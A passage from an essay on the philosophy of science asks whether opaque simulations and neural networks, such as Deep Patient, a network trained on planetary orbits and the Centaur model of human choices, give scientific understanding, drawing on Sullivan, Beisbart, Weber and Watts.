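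The philosopher Eric Winsberg uses "opaque" more broadly, applying it to climate models because the people who build them do not always know which features account for their successes. The valley model was also opaque in this sense. Its rules were public, but only Janssen's replication seven years later showed where the fit came from.

Climate modellers have sometimes accepted this kind of ignorance. Grüne-Yanoff takes an example from G. Küppers and the philosopher Johannes Lenhard. An early model of the atmosphere, which used six basic equations from hydrodynamics, reproduced the patterns of wind and pressure for about four simulated weeks before the flow broke down into chaos. The modellers could not find an error that explained this. They then assumed, among other things, that the atmosphere preserves its kinetic energy, although they knew that friction turns some of it into heat. With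 this false assumption, the simulation stayed stable.

Lenhard holds that simulation can give scientists control of a system without insight into it. They learn by trial how it responds and can make it behave as they need, but cannot say from theory why it does so. This is a weaker sense of control than Ratti's, which requires that someone can trace how a result came about.

Whether the control Lenhard describes amounts to understanding depends on what the modeller can do without the program. If she has to run it again for every new question, she is like Grimm's man who hears from a reliable friend why the coffee spilled. After many runs, she may be able to predict roughly what will happen before she starts the program. De Regt treats this ability as a sign that a theory is intelligible to someone. She then understands the model, but she understands the atmosphere only as far as the model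 resembles it, and the model's treatment of friction does not.

Grüne-Yanoff allows that such a model gives some understanding, which he calls a possible functional analysis. The false assumption suggests that something in the real atmosphere must dampen instabilities, though it doesn't show what. He thinks the valley model would have given the same kind of understanding if it had reproduced the departure around 1300. But modellers should not produce that result by adding a rule that each departing household leads many others to leave, because the rule would practically restate the exodus they wanted to explain.

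Scientists can also rely on a method without understanding it. Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers may trust opaque methods for making images of black holes, provided that other methods independently check the results. Climate modellers can compare their results with new measurements of the atmosphere, but the valley has only one history, and Axtell and colleagues had already used it to tune the model.

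### Do the rules make sense of anyone?

Weber would have asked whether a motive makes sense of an agent's rule, and whether people really behave that way. The rules in the valley do well on the first question, since anyone can see why a family short of maize looks for another field and prefers one nearby. Axtell and colleagues call such rules "anthropologically plausible", but for Weber plausibility only made an interpretation worth testing. The motives are also very limited. The valley's people held ceremonies in a special building, the kiva, but no simulated family stays because of a kiva, and none shares its maize with a hungry neighbour. The rules make sense by the modellers' habits of thought, which the valley's people may not have shared.

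Thresholds are a harder case, because Granovetter defined them so that they don't depend on any particular motive. Weber had written that people who all put up their umbrellas when a shower starts are not acting socially, since each responds to the rain and not to the others. Granovetter replied that some of them surely do look at what the others are doing. But if a man has an umbrella threshold of 20 per cent, we know only that he keeps his closed until a fifth of the people have opened theirs. Weber would also want to know why, for example whether he is afraid of looking foolish or takes the other umbrellas as a sign that the rain will last.

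A model can succeed even when its rules correspond to no motive. One of Grüne-Yanoff's examples is the Ising model, which physicists use for magnets, where each atom responds to its neighbours. Economists have used the same model for markets in which traders influence one another. Atoms have no motives, so whatever the model explains about both magnets and markets cannot depend on motives. It gives scientific understanding of how a whole depends on how its parts interact. If the rules in a crowd simulation were like this, Weber would class the result with the ringtone statistic as it stood before anyone had listened to the phones.

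Weber accepted that such regularities still belong in an explanation, and the riot shows why. It stopped because nobody had a threshold of 1, but no one in the square knew this or acted on it. The historian could interview all hundred people without discovering why the riot stopped, so she needs the model to explain it.

The modeller needs the historian too. Granovetter points out that a person's threshold can change from one riot to the next, because it depends on the benefits and risks of the particular situation. A man who would wait for thirty others before attacking a police station may break a window for his own mother without waiting for anyone. To estimate his threshold at the next funeral, the modeller has to know what that evening will mean to him. Some researchers now have language models play the people instead of writing rules for them. A modeller who does write the rules can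 read them and argue with the historian about whether they make sense, but the data scientist who fitted a function to data on ten thousand residents has no such rules to discuss.

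## Can a model that nobody can follow give understanding?

The data scientist can print out every parameter of her riot model, but nobody who reads the printout will learn why it gave the man with the stone a score of 0.8. Someone might still learn from the model why people riot, because understanding a model, which means knowing how it gets from a resident's records to a score, is different from using it to understand riots. Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that people can use a model to understand a phenomenon even if they mostly can't follow how the model works.

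She has deep neural networks in mind, which are predictive models arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds them up and applies a simple function to the sums. Training starts with random weights. A program repeatedly compares the network's answers with the right ones and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors. The programmer chooses the number of layers and how the training runs, but not the weights, of which there may be hundreds of millions.

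The argument has six steps:

1. Understanding how a model works and understanding a phenomenon by means of the model are different achievements.
2. People often understand a phenomenon by means of a model that they can't see into completely.
3. Only a total black box, of which we know nothing except what goes in and what comes out, would make this impossible. A neural network is not a total black box, because its makers know how they built, trained and tested it, and can find out roughly which features it responds to.
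4. Some networks that are equally opaque differ greatly in how much understanding they give.
5. These networks also differ in how much independent evidence connects what the model relies on with the phenomenon itself.
6. So a lack of this evidence, which she calls link uncertainty, is what mainly prevents understanding, and opacity is not.

For the second step, she gives the example of a climate model that has to compute factorials, such as 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. One program writes out the whole chain before it multiplies anything, while another keeps a running product. The climate scientist doesn't need to know which program the model uses. Schelling's model of segregation is similar. He put two kinds of coin on a board and moved a coin if fewer than 30 per cent of its neighbours were of its own kind. We learn nothing more about segregation by following a particular coin, or by finding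 out whether a person or a computer moved it. Schelling lacked evidence that real families move for this reason, and researchers found some only many years later.

### Three equally opaque networks

The fourth and fifth steps depend on a comparison of three networks. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York trained the first, called Deep Patient, on the medical records of about 700,000 people. They then tested whether it could predict which of 78 diseases doctors would newly diagnose in 76,214 of these patients. It did better than competing models, even for schizophrenia, which doctors find hard to predict. "We can build these models, but we don't know how they work," said Joel Dudley, one of its makers. But Deep Patient had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy to predict. The researchers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups,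 so knowing that a patient had the test is of little help. Sullivan infers that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests, as well as disease. She thinks researchers can use it to form hypotheses for clinical trials and long-term studies to test, but can't yet use it to explain why people fall ill.

Andre Esteva and colleagues trained the second network on photographs of skin to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles, and reported in 2017 that it did this better than dermatologists. Doctors already had ample evidence that a mole's appearance is a good guide to whether it is cancerous, which is why they use appearance to decide whether to take a biopsy. Link uncertainty is therefore low, and a doctor can use the network to understand why one mole needs a biopsy and another doesn't. This holds only for light skin, because Esteva's team trained the network mainly on photographs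 of white people.

Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski trained the third network to classify faces, using dating-site photographs of white Americans who had stated their sexual orientation. Given five photographs each of a gay person and a straight person, it picked out the gay person in 91 per cent of male pairs and 83 per cent of female pairs. Wang and Kosinski took this as support for the theory that exposure to hormones before birth shapes both sexual orientation and the face. But the network relied partly on grooming and on how people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with hormones in the womb. There is also independent evidence against the theory. So this network is very accurate and no more opaque than the other two, but it gives no understanding of where sexual orientation comes from.

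The faces case is the most convincing, because making the network easier to follow would not help. If we could read every weight, we would know exactly how it used hairstyles, but we would still have no evidence about hormones.

### What the comparison leaves open

If someone grows three plants in a dark cupboard, gives them different amounts of water, and finds that the best-watered plant grows tallest, she learns that water matters. She learns nothing about the effect of light, because all three plants had equally little. Similarly, comparing three equally opaque networks can show that evidence for the link matters, but not that opacity does no harm. All three might give more understanding if people could follow them.

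In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, the philosopher Claus Beisbart repeats an objection he had made earlier with a colleague, Räz, that Sullivan leaves out actual explanations of the phenomenon. They argue that understanding why a phenomenon happens requires an actual explanation, not just a possible one. Deep Patient may not provide even a possible explanation of schizophrenia, because it shows how schizophrenia can be predicted from medical records, which is a matter of prediction and not of the disease.

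The comparison with factorials is also weaker than it looks. We know what a factorial is, so we know what the program calculates, however it does it. Nobody has a comparable definition for the tasks that people give to neural networks. For example, a network might read handwritten digits from black-and-white pictures of 28 by 28 dots. There are about 10^236 such pictures, and nobody knows a rule that picks out the sevens, which is why people train a network to do it. Schelling, by contrast, knew the rule in his model from the start, because he chose it himself.

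It is unclear why neural networks do so well on new cases. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues shuffled the labels on a large set of pictures, so that a dog might be labelled as a ship, and found that standard networks could memorise all the wrong labels. Networks of the same kind, trained on the correct labels, can classify pictures they have never seen. Existing theory used how much a model can memorise to predict how well it will generalise, so it could not account for the difference. We therefore can't fully explain why networks score well on test cases, and we don't know where they will start to fail.

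Relying on a model that nobody can follow can be dangerous in practice. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described several models that had learned from hospital records which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One consisted of rules that people could read, including a rule that patients with asthma were at lower risk. This was true in the data because the hospitals had sent such patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A doctor who followed the rule would have sent them home. A neural network trained on the same records was more accurate, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients because it had probably learned the same thing and they couldn't tell what else it had learned.

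Sullivan would call this a failure of the link between the model and the disease, but the researchers found it because they could read one of the models. The same could happen with skin cancer. Suppose doctors tend to lay a ruler beside a mole when it worries them, and a network learns to associate rulers with cancer. The evidence that a mole's appearance indicates cancer would be as good as ever, but it wouldn't show what the network was relying on. Tamir and Shech therefore find the notion of a link ambiguous, and distinguish empirical failures of the link from failures of representation. The ruler example is a failure of representation. The network doesn't represent what doctors suppose it does, and nobody could discover this by studying moles.

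Florian Boge draws a related distinction between two kinds of opacity. People may not know *how* a network computes its results, or they may not know *what* it has learned about the world. Factorial programs and Schelling's coins are opaque only in how they work, and Sullivan is right that this does little harm. In the ruler example, people don't know what the network has learned, and none of her harmless black boxes is opaque in that way.

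### Looking for the explanation inside the network

Beisbart asks under what conditions a network could give someone an explanation. His main case is weather forecasting. Jonathan Weyn and colleagues trained networks on past weather, with almost no meteorology built in, and the networks' forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading European weather centre. Later networks have outperformed traditional simulations. Suppose such a network correctly predicts a thunderstorm. The scientist who trained and ran it knew the storm was coming, but did she understand why?

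On his account, which condenses several theories of understanding, the scientist needs an explanation that is correct, that she accepts for good reasons, and that she can use, for instance to infer what would have happened if the air had been drier. He restates what she gets from the network as an argument: today's readings are such and such, tomorrow's weather depends on them in the way that the network computes, and therefore there will be a thunderstorm. To be an explanation, the argument would have to contain something like a law, a cause or a mechanism, or a pattern of reasoning that also accounts for many other phenomena. The second premise might contain a law of nature in disguised form, but she has no way of knowing whether it does.

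An ordinary weather simulation performs more steps than anyone could check, so it is opaque in Humphreys's sense. But its programmers know that it contains laws, because they put the equations of fluid motion into it. Beisbart concludes that the problem with neural networks is instead that nobody can describe what they do in terms of air and water.

Strong evidence for the link does not solve this problem. A long record of correct forecasts is good evidence that tomorrow's weather depends on today's readings in the way the network computes. The scientist can then rely completely on the second premise and still be unable to state it. Sullivan could reply that she asks for more than correct forecasts, since the evidence has to connect the causes or dependencies that the model uncovers with those at work in the world. But to make that connection, someone has to know which dependencies the model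 has uncovered.

The scientist could also experiment with the network, for example by lowering the humidity in the input to see whether the storm disappears. Beisbart answers that, strictly speaking, only the scientist and the computer together can then make the inference, and that they still may not have an explanation. This seems too strict as a general rule, because people who use pencil and paper to work out what a theory implies still understand the theory. Beisbart accepts that researchers can learn about causes by running a model many times. His example is a study by Benedikt Knüsel and Christoph Baumberger, who trained a simpler learned model on the factors that heat and cool the Earth. The model reproduced the warming of recent decades only when they included the effect of human emissions. But they could infer that emissions were a cause only because they already had reason to think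 that no other important factor was missing from the data. The explanation of how emissions warm the air came from the physics of greenhouse gases, not from the model.

In another study, Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained a network on the observed orbits of the planets and then recovered Newton's law of gravitation from the network. They had designed it so that each connection stands for the force between two bodies, and had built in two of Newton's laws of motion. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out".

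### A network that learned the planets

Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses and could predict where a planet would be. Newton explained the ellipses, and much else, by a force between any two bodies, F = G·m₁·m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network that can predict orbits as Kepler did, with no physics built in, has also learned Newton's force law.

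They simulated ten million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions of the bodies at intervals of either a week or six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 small steps and treated each step as a symbol, so that an orbit became a string of symbols, like a text. A network of 109 million parameters, of the type used for language models, learned to predict the next symbol. On solar systems that were not in its training data, its predictions scored above 0.9999, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

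To find out what the network had learned, Vafa and colleagues gave it new tasks with few examples. Someone who knows Newton's mechanics and has only a few measurements of a new quantity will expect it to depend on masses, relative positions and velocities, since these determine everything else. Vafa and colleagues made up 100 small datasets in which the quantity depended only on these, and trained a copy of the network on each. The copies often gave similar answers for very different planetary systems and different answers for nearly identical ones.

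They also gave the network the true force at one in a hundred of the recorded positions in our own solar system, but it predicted the rest badly. A simple method that had the same sample of forces, along with the true masses, positions and velocities, did well, so the task was feasible. Then they trained the network to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and used a program to search for a short formula that fit its predictions. On five samples, the program found five different formulas, one of them F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)). Three of the five don't include distance. The program found Newton's law every time when it was given the predictions of a model that had the true quantities.

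The network seems to have learned a patchwork of shortcuts that work for orbits. Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. They took networks that had learned to predict legal moves and trained them to reconstruct the board. The networks often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the true one, so they had kept what their original task required.

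Both sides can use the experiment. The predicted orbits were certainly right, since the researchers had generated the data from Newton's laws, yet a person who used the network to learn about gravity would have learned nonsense. This supports Beisbart's view that accurate prediction leaves open whether a model contains any explanation. Sullivan can say that the dependencies in the network don't match those in the solar system, so the link she requires is missing and her theory predicts no understanding. But Vafa and colleagues discovered the failure only by examining the network, and they knew what to test for because Newton had already found the answer.

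### How far to trust explanations made afterwards

There are many methods for explaining a trained network. The simplest for pictures is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that most affected the result. If a network distinguishes wolves from dogs and the map highlights the snow, the network is relying on the wrong feature. Wang and Kosinski's own maps showed that their network put great weight on make-up and hairstyles. But in 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the weights of trained networks and found that some popular methods still produced much the same maps, so those maps can't have shown what the networks had learned. Another method looks for the smallest change in the input that would have changed the result, but it can produce contradictory answers.

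In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) studied the planetary case more closely by looking inside the networks for combinations of internal values that rise and fall with a known quantity, such as the force. They first examined the network that Vafa and colleagues had trained, and found that it had only a blurred map of space. Each step of a coordinate was a separate symbol, so the network had to learn that step 3,000 lies next to step 3,001, and it never fully did. Points on a circular orbit came out as fuzzy clouds, so the network couldn't tell the distances it needed to work out the force.

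Liu and colleagues then trained networks on actual coordinates, with a single planet in each system, and added small random errors to the past positions so that the networks would learn to recover from their own mistakes. They also varied how much of the past the network could use:

| Past positions available | Match with the force | Match with the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
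| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

Given a hundred past positions, the network fitted an ellipse and continued the curve, as in Kepler's astronomy. Given only two, it had to work from the planet's present motion, as in Newton's mechanics, and it came to represent the force. The network given a hundred positions predicted better over long stretches, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to small errors. Researchers selecting by accuracy alone would therefore have chosen the network that represents the force less well.

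This is more encouraging for opaque models than the earlier experiment, and it shows that failing to find a law in one network is little evidence about the next. But Liu and colleagues concede that their method finds only what someone looks for. An astronomer of Kepler's day, with no concept of gravitational force, would not have thought to search for it. Liu and colleagues gave the network two past positions because they knew that Newton's mechanics needs no more. This is also explanation in, explanation out, though much less went in than in Lemos's study. Their method also shows that one can read the force off the network's internal values, but not that the network uses it to make predictions. Vafa and colleagues had raised this doubt about such methods in general, since several quantities may be readable when the model relies on only one of them. On Beisbart's account, a network that contains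 the right variable doesn't contain the explanation unless it uses that variable to predict.

Sullivan (2022) argues in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* that how much evidence and transparency we should require of a model depends on the stakes. If wrongly accepting a model would hurt people, we need more independent evidence that its findings hold in the world, beginning with the data. For example, to study racial bias in police stops in the United States, researchers used records of the race that officers perceived the person stopped to be. The researchers thought that asking the person, or having someone else judge from the driving-licence photograph, might give fewer errors. When the stakes are high, we also need to be more certain about what the model relies on. A theory that connects faces with sexual orientation recalls a long history of pseudoscience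 used to justify racism and eugenics, so anyone who bases such a theory on a neural network has to show in detail what the network responds to, which isn't necessary for a network that sorts handwritten digits.

This partly answers her critics. The stakes can change how sure we need to be, but we still need to be sure of the same things. If a map can misrepresent what a face network relies on, it can do the same for a skin network, and a doctor who passes on its explanation to a patient has the same gap in knowledge, even if less depends on it. She can reply that a rough check is often enough, as it is in most of science. That is reasonable, but it makes opacity a matter of degree and gives up the idea that opacity is mostly irrelevant.

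### Skill without explanation

The philosophers discussed so far take understanding to mean knowing why something happens. In *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, Stuart says he thinks philosophers have neglected a practical kind. He defines a person as having pragmatic understanding of a system if she has the skills to manipulate it robustly and successfully for her purposes, and deserves credit for having acquired them. A radiologist, for example, has learned to find tumours in X-rays that other people miss, though she may be unable to describe how she does it. Her good eyesight alone does not count as understanding, because she did nothing to earn it.

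Scientists can gain this kind of understanding with opaque tools. Stuart's example is AlphaFold, a program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. A laboratory that has learned to use it well has some pragmatic understanding of protein folding. The program has none, in his view, because it is not responsible for anything it does. He adds that explanatory understanding often requires practical skill, because a person has to learn how to draw inferences from an explanation.

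The skill is mainly in using the tool, and Stuart says that it extends to proteins or weather only indirectly. It doesn't always extend very far. A farmer who has learned when to trust the forecast may get his hay in before the rain every summer. He understands haymaking, and he understands forecasts in a way that most people don't, but he may have no idea why it rains. A biochemist who uses a protein's predicted shape to decide which part to alter does learn about the protein itself, because she then observes the effect of the alteration in the laboratory.

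### Dependence and grasp

The first of the five conditions drawn from earlier writers is that understanding shows what the phenomenon depends on. On this condition, Sullivan's argument is strongest where a model is accurate for the wrong reasons. Looking inside a network cannot establish that hormones shape faces or that moles with a certain appearance are cancerous, because that takes evidence about hormones and moles. Beisbart's argument is stronger where the evidence about the world is good and the open question is what the network has picked up. There, someone can be sure that a forecast depends on today's readings without knowing how any single reading affects it, and she won't learn this from further successful forecasts.

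The second condition is that a person can grasp the dependence and use it. The critics have the better case here. A scientist who has to query the network every time she wants to know what drier air would have done is no better off than the climate modeller who has to rerun her simulation for every new question. If the scientist learns to anticipate the network's outputs, Stuart would count this as a skill, but she still needs evidence linking the network to the weather before she can claim to understand the weather and not only the network.

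Sullivan considers the worry that once researchers have followed up a network's hints and confirmed them, the confirmed findings might give all the understanding and the model none. She answers that Schelling's model still explains segregation after researchers have confirmed that families do move for the reasons it assumes, and that the same would be true of Deep Patient. But anyone with a board and some coins can still watch Schelling's districts form one move at a time, whereas nobody can follow Deep Patient in that way. If trials confirmed every pattern in Deep Patient, a doctor who wanted to know why her patient had developed schizophrenia would read the trials rather than consult the model.

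## Does predicting what people do amount to understanding them?

People have reasons for most of what they choose to do, but not for having a mole, and a planet has no reason for its orbit. A model that predicts people's choices therefore raises a question that the skin network did not, which is whether its users understand those reasons. A forecaster might predict a choice correctly, with no link uncertainty, and still not see why it made sense to the person who made it. Sociologists disagree about how much this matters.

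### Explanations that make sense

Watts (2014), in *Common sense and sociological explanations*, argued that sociologists explain actions much as everyone else does, by citing the intentions, beliefs, circumstances and opportunities of the people involved. He called this rationalizable action. It works well in daily life, where we deal with people we know and soon find out when we have misjudged them. A sociologist who explains a revolution gets no such correction. Watts objected that sociologists defend an explanation on the grounds that it makes sense, then let readers conclude that it identifies the cause.

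Abel's sociologist, who could have made sense of either result about harvests and weddings, was in the same danger. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld, whom Watts cites, put his readers in her position. In a 1949 review of a study of American soldiers in the Second World War, he presented some unsurprising claims as its findings, for example that men from the country were in better spirits than men from the city because they were more used to hardship. He then revealed that the study had found the opposite.

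Watts's main example is rational choice theory, which explains behaviour by assuming that people choose whatever serves their aims best. Its first versions made precise predictions, many of which failed. Its defenders then allowed for unselfish aims, poor information and even habit. Watts thinks that in doing so they stopped asking whether the theory predicted anything and asked only whether it made behaviour understandable.

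Watts wanted sociologists to test their explanations by prediction. They could do this by predicting what researchers would find in data not used to construct the explanations, without having to forecast events such as revolutions. He held that passing such tests is necessary but not sufficient for a scientific explanation, and he expected the explanations that survived to be less satisfying than the old ones.

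Watts also accuses Davidson of treating it as self-evident that the reasons people give for their actions cause those actions. This is unfair, because Davidson's distinction between having a reason and acting on it is very close to Watts's own complaint about sociologists.

### A defence of Verstehen

Turco and Zuckerman replied in *Verstehen for Sociology* (2017). They agreed that making sense of an action differs from establishing its cause, and that sociologists often stop once they have made sense of it. But they pointed out that Watts had shown only that *Verstehen* is not enough to establish a cause, so it might still help sociologists find causes.

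Turco and Zuckerman discuss Granovetter's threshold model, in which people take up a practice once enough others have. The sociologist Stanley Lieberson had a similar model for matters of taste, in which people also drop the practice when too many others have taken it up. Parents may like a first name that other families use until every class has three children called by it. Turco and Zuckerman think a researcher who wants to predict how a new practice will spread can choose between the models by imagining herself in the participants' position. Someone who joins a protest for a shared cause loses nothing when more people come, but someone who wants to look distinctive stands out less. Watts could answer that data would also show which model fits. But the researcher would have to wait for the data, and in the meantime *Verstehen* gives her a hypothesis to test.

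Their best example comes from psychology. Since the late 1960s, experimenters have divided strangers into groups on trivial grounds, such as whether they prefer paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, and found that people then favour their own group. This looked like a reflex with no reason behind it. The psychologist Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues asked how the situation looked to a participant. She knows almost nothing about the others except who is in which group, and she knows that they know equally little about her. If cooperation is beneficial, she can reasonably guess that everyone will use the groups to decide whom to help, and she may worry about her reputation in her own. If this reasoning explains the favouritism, it should disappear when people know which group they are in but this is not common knowledge. Yamagishi and colleagues ran that experiment, and it did.

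Yamagishi's explanation passed the kind of test Watts wanted, and nobody would have thought of the test without asking what the participants were thinking. Turco and Zuckerman also defend ethnographers, whom Watts had left out. An ethnographer who lives among the people she studies hears their explanations before and during an event as well as afterwards, so she depends less on stories told in hindsight.

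Watts answered that he and his critics disagreed less than they supposed. He said he had not meant that *Verstehen* is a distraction, and he granted that his remarks about a tension between interpretable and causally valid explanations were easy to misread. They still differ, mainly in emphasis. Watts worried that some sociologists never test their plausible stories, while his critics worried that some would stop looking for plausible stories at all.

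### Four kinds of research

Jake Hofman, Watts and colleagues, in *Integrating explanation and prediction in computational social science* (2021), gave the two aims a place in one scheme. They ask two things about a study. Does it examine particular causes or features, or does it try to predict outcomes as accurately as possible? And does it apply only to conditions like those in the data, or also to conditions that somebody has changed? The examples in this table come from the riot:

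| | Studies particular features | Predicts outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| **Conditions stay the same** | *Descriptive:* what share of the stone-throwers had a relative in prison? | *Predictive:* which residents will throw stones next time? |
| **Conditions change** | *Explanatory:* does keeping the police out of sight reduce stone-throwing? | *Integrative:* how many stones will people throw at the next funeral if the police stay out of sight? |

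Descriptive studies neither explain nor predict. Hofman and colleagues thought that social scientists did too little integrative work, which does both. A researcher may show that hiding the police has some effect without being able to predict how large it will be next time. An accurate forecaster may have no idea whether her forecast will still be accurate once the police change their habits.

This is better than the choice Watts offered in 2014 between unsatisfying science and satisfying stories. But "explanatory" here means estimating the effect of a cause, so a study could belong in the last cell even if nobody knew what the stones meant to the people who threw them. Weber's uninterpretable regularities would fit in any cell of the table.

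### The Fragile Families Challenge

Social scientists can also find out how well anyone predicts a given outcome by setting many teams the same task. The sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues organised the best-known test of this kind in 2017 and published the results in 2020. They used data from the Fragile Families study, which had followed several thousand children born in large American cities around 2000. By the time the children were nine, the study had collected nearly 13,000 variables on 4,242 families through parent interviews, tests of the children and home visits. The study's researchers had also gathered data at age 15 but had not yet released them.

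The organisers gave the teams all the data up to age nine, along with the outcomes at 15 for half the families. The teams had to predict six outcomes for the rest: the child's school grades and perseverance, whether the household suffered material hardship, whether it was evicted, and whether the main caregiver lost a job or took part in job training. The organisers scored the predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average for every family.

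Some of the 160 teams that sent in valid entries used the most powerful learning methods of the day. The best entries scored about 0.2 for hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The organisers compared these entries with a simple statistical model that used only four variables: the mother's race, marital status and education when the child was born, and the same or a similar outcome at age nine. The best entries did only slightly better. Aldana and colleagues add that the teams used widely different approaches and still arrived at similar predictions, which suggests that the data limited accuracy more than the methods of 2017 did.

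Salganik and colleagues noted that social scientists have to reconcile these scores with the belief that they understand how such lives go. They can partly do so by treating causes as Kries did, as conditions that make an outcome more likely but not certain. Researchers may be right that poverty harms children's schooling and still be unable to predict one girl's grades. But if someone claims to understand why the girl did badly, the scores are a reason to ask what that person knows that the 13,000 variables left out.

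### Ten million choices

Psychologists can collect far more regular behaviour in the laboratory. For *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues turned 160 psychological experiments into written transcripts, each recording one participant's whole session. The collection, called Psych-101, covers about 60,000 people and 10.7 million choices. Some participants chose repeatedly between gambling machines with unknown payouts, and others memorised lists or learned to sort shapes.

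Binz and colleagues then took Llama, a language model that Meta had trained to predict the next word in large amounts of text, and trained it further to predict each participant's next response. They left its 70 billion parameters unchanged and added new ones amounting to 0.15 per cent of the total. They called the result Centaur.

Centaur was trained on data from 90 per cent of the participants and tested on the rest. The score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability a model gave to the person's actual choice, averaged over all choices, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, Llama without the extra training 0.58, and a set of established psychological models, each made for one kind of task, 0.56. A model would get Centaur's score by always giving the person's actual choice a probability of about 64 per cent, and the older models' score by always giving it about 57 per cent.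 Centaur beat the older models in every experiment but one.

The comparison slightly favours Centaur, because Binz and colleagues fitted each older model with a single set of parameters for all participants, whereas Centaur can pick up a person's habits from the transcript of her earlier choices. The tests on new experiments are therefore more impressive. In one task in Psych-101, participants sent spaceships to planets in search of treasure. Centaur also predicted choices better than competing models did in a version with magic carpets, which it had not been trained on. On a game with three gambling options it scored 0.42 (lower is better), while an older model fitted to the most similar two-option game scored 0.98, hardly better than guessing.

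Predicting one choice at a time is easier than producing a whole session. After each prediction, the model receives the person's actual choice, so its mistakes don't accumulate. Binz and colleagues therefore also let Centaur continue from its own choices, and found that it earned about as much as people do in a gambling task and explored the options in a similar way. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) is less favourable. In one of its tests, the better option became the worse one halfway through, and in some runs Centaur never changed its choice. In another gambling task, people explore more when they have more turns left. Centaur didn't reproduce this effect, which the task was designed to measure, even though it had been trained on that kind of task.

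### Does it use the task?

Several psychologists suspected that Centaur's predictions relied on patterns in people's button presses, such as a tendency to repeat the last choice, rather than on the experiments themselves. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this on the four tasks Centaur predicted best, including one in which participants decide whether to plant trees with different amounts of leaves and branches in two gardens. They removed the instructions, replaced them with an order to choose the letter J every time, or deleted everything except the letters the participant had chosen.

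Centaur did worse in all three conditions, but with no instructions or with the false ones, it still beat the older psychological models on all four tasks. With only the letters, it beat them on two. Liu and Ding concluded that it doesn't truly understand instructions, but added that this did not invalidate the general approach.

The false instruction is a weaker test than it looks, because Centaur is built to predict what a participant will do, and the transcript shows a participant who keeps choosing letters other than J. A person asked to guess the next letter would also conclude that this participant was not following the instruction. The test with only the letters is harder to dismiss, because it shows that on some tasks a model can outperform psychological theories without any information about what the participant was choosing between.

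Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, examined the question more thoroughly. They trained fourteen smaller language models on Psych-101 and tested eight of them on 27 experiments, removing information in stages. The middle column gives the share of the models' advantage over guessing that survived:

| What the models received | Advantage kept | Example |
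|---|---|---|
| The full transcript | 100% | "You see a small white triangle. You press R. The correct category is R." |
| The transcript without instructions | 84% | The same |
| The transcript without its content | −12% | "You see a shape. You press R", with the result also blanked out |
| Only the choices, with a minimal instruction | −26% | "R" |

The models did not need most of the instructions, as Liu and Ding had found, but they needed information about what the participants had seen and what results they had got. On most tasks, therefore, the sequence of choices does not explain the models' success. Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, found something similar for Centaur itself. On nine studies in which programmers read and judged code, it matched their answers better than Llama did, and it depended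 more on information about the task and less on earlier answers.

The negative figures need some caution, however. A model that merely lacked information should score zero, the level of guessing, but these models scored lower. They were making confident wrong predictions, probably in part because their training had not included transcripts with phrases like "a shape" in place of the details. Some of the loss may therefore come from the unfamiliar wording.

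A second test avoids this problem by changing only the order of the earlier trials. In one experiment, people picked the odd one out from three objects, and each set of three was unrelated to the one before. Shuffling the sets hardly changed the models' predictions. In another, people chose between money now and more money later, and each offer depended on their last answer. Shuffling these trials did change the predictions, as it should.

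The models were less reliable outside the experiments they had trained on. One with 0.6 billion parameters could match a copy of Centaur on new participants in the old experiments, but on eighteen new experiments, only three of the fourteen models beat the best language model not trained on people's choices. Binz and colleagues had presented Centaur as able to predict behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words, and these results make that claim look too broad.

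### What would it rule out?

Even a model that uses the right information may not be a theory. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, call Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. They compare it with older computer models of the mind, such as ACT-R and Soar, which propose specific mechanisms for memory and decision that rule out certain results. No serious theory of memory allows people to recall an event better the longer ago it happened, or to remember long lists of words better than short ones. Centaur would probably have learned either pattern if it had been trained on invented data that showed it.

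Binz and colleagues found that Centaur predicts people better than it predicts an artificial player, getting 64 per cent of people's responses right against 35 per cent of the player's. This shows that training on human choices affected its predictions. It doesn't answer Orr and colleagues' objection that nothing in the design would have stopped Centaur from learning the artificial player's behaviour instead. Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, make a similar criticism and report that the model behaves very implausibly when an experiment is changed in simple ways. According to a news report in *Science* (2025), critics found that it could recall far more digits than people can and respond faster than any person.

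Oh and Gobet accept that their own models "explain nothing about how a choice is generated" and propose a more modest use for them.

### A ceiling for theories

The same person may choose differently when she faces the same problem twice, so no theory can predict every choice. To judge a theory that gets 70 per cent of choices right, a psychologist needs to know whether 72 or 95 per cent was possible. A good predictive model gives her an estimate of this limit, which psychologists call the noise ceiling. Comparing the theory with the model choice by choice can also show her where people behave predictably in a way that the theory misses.

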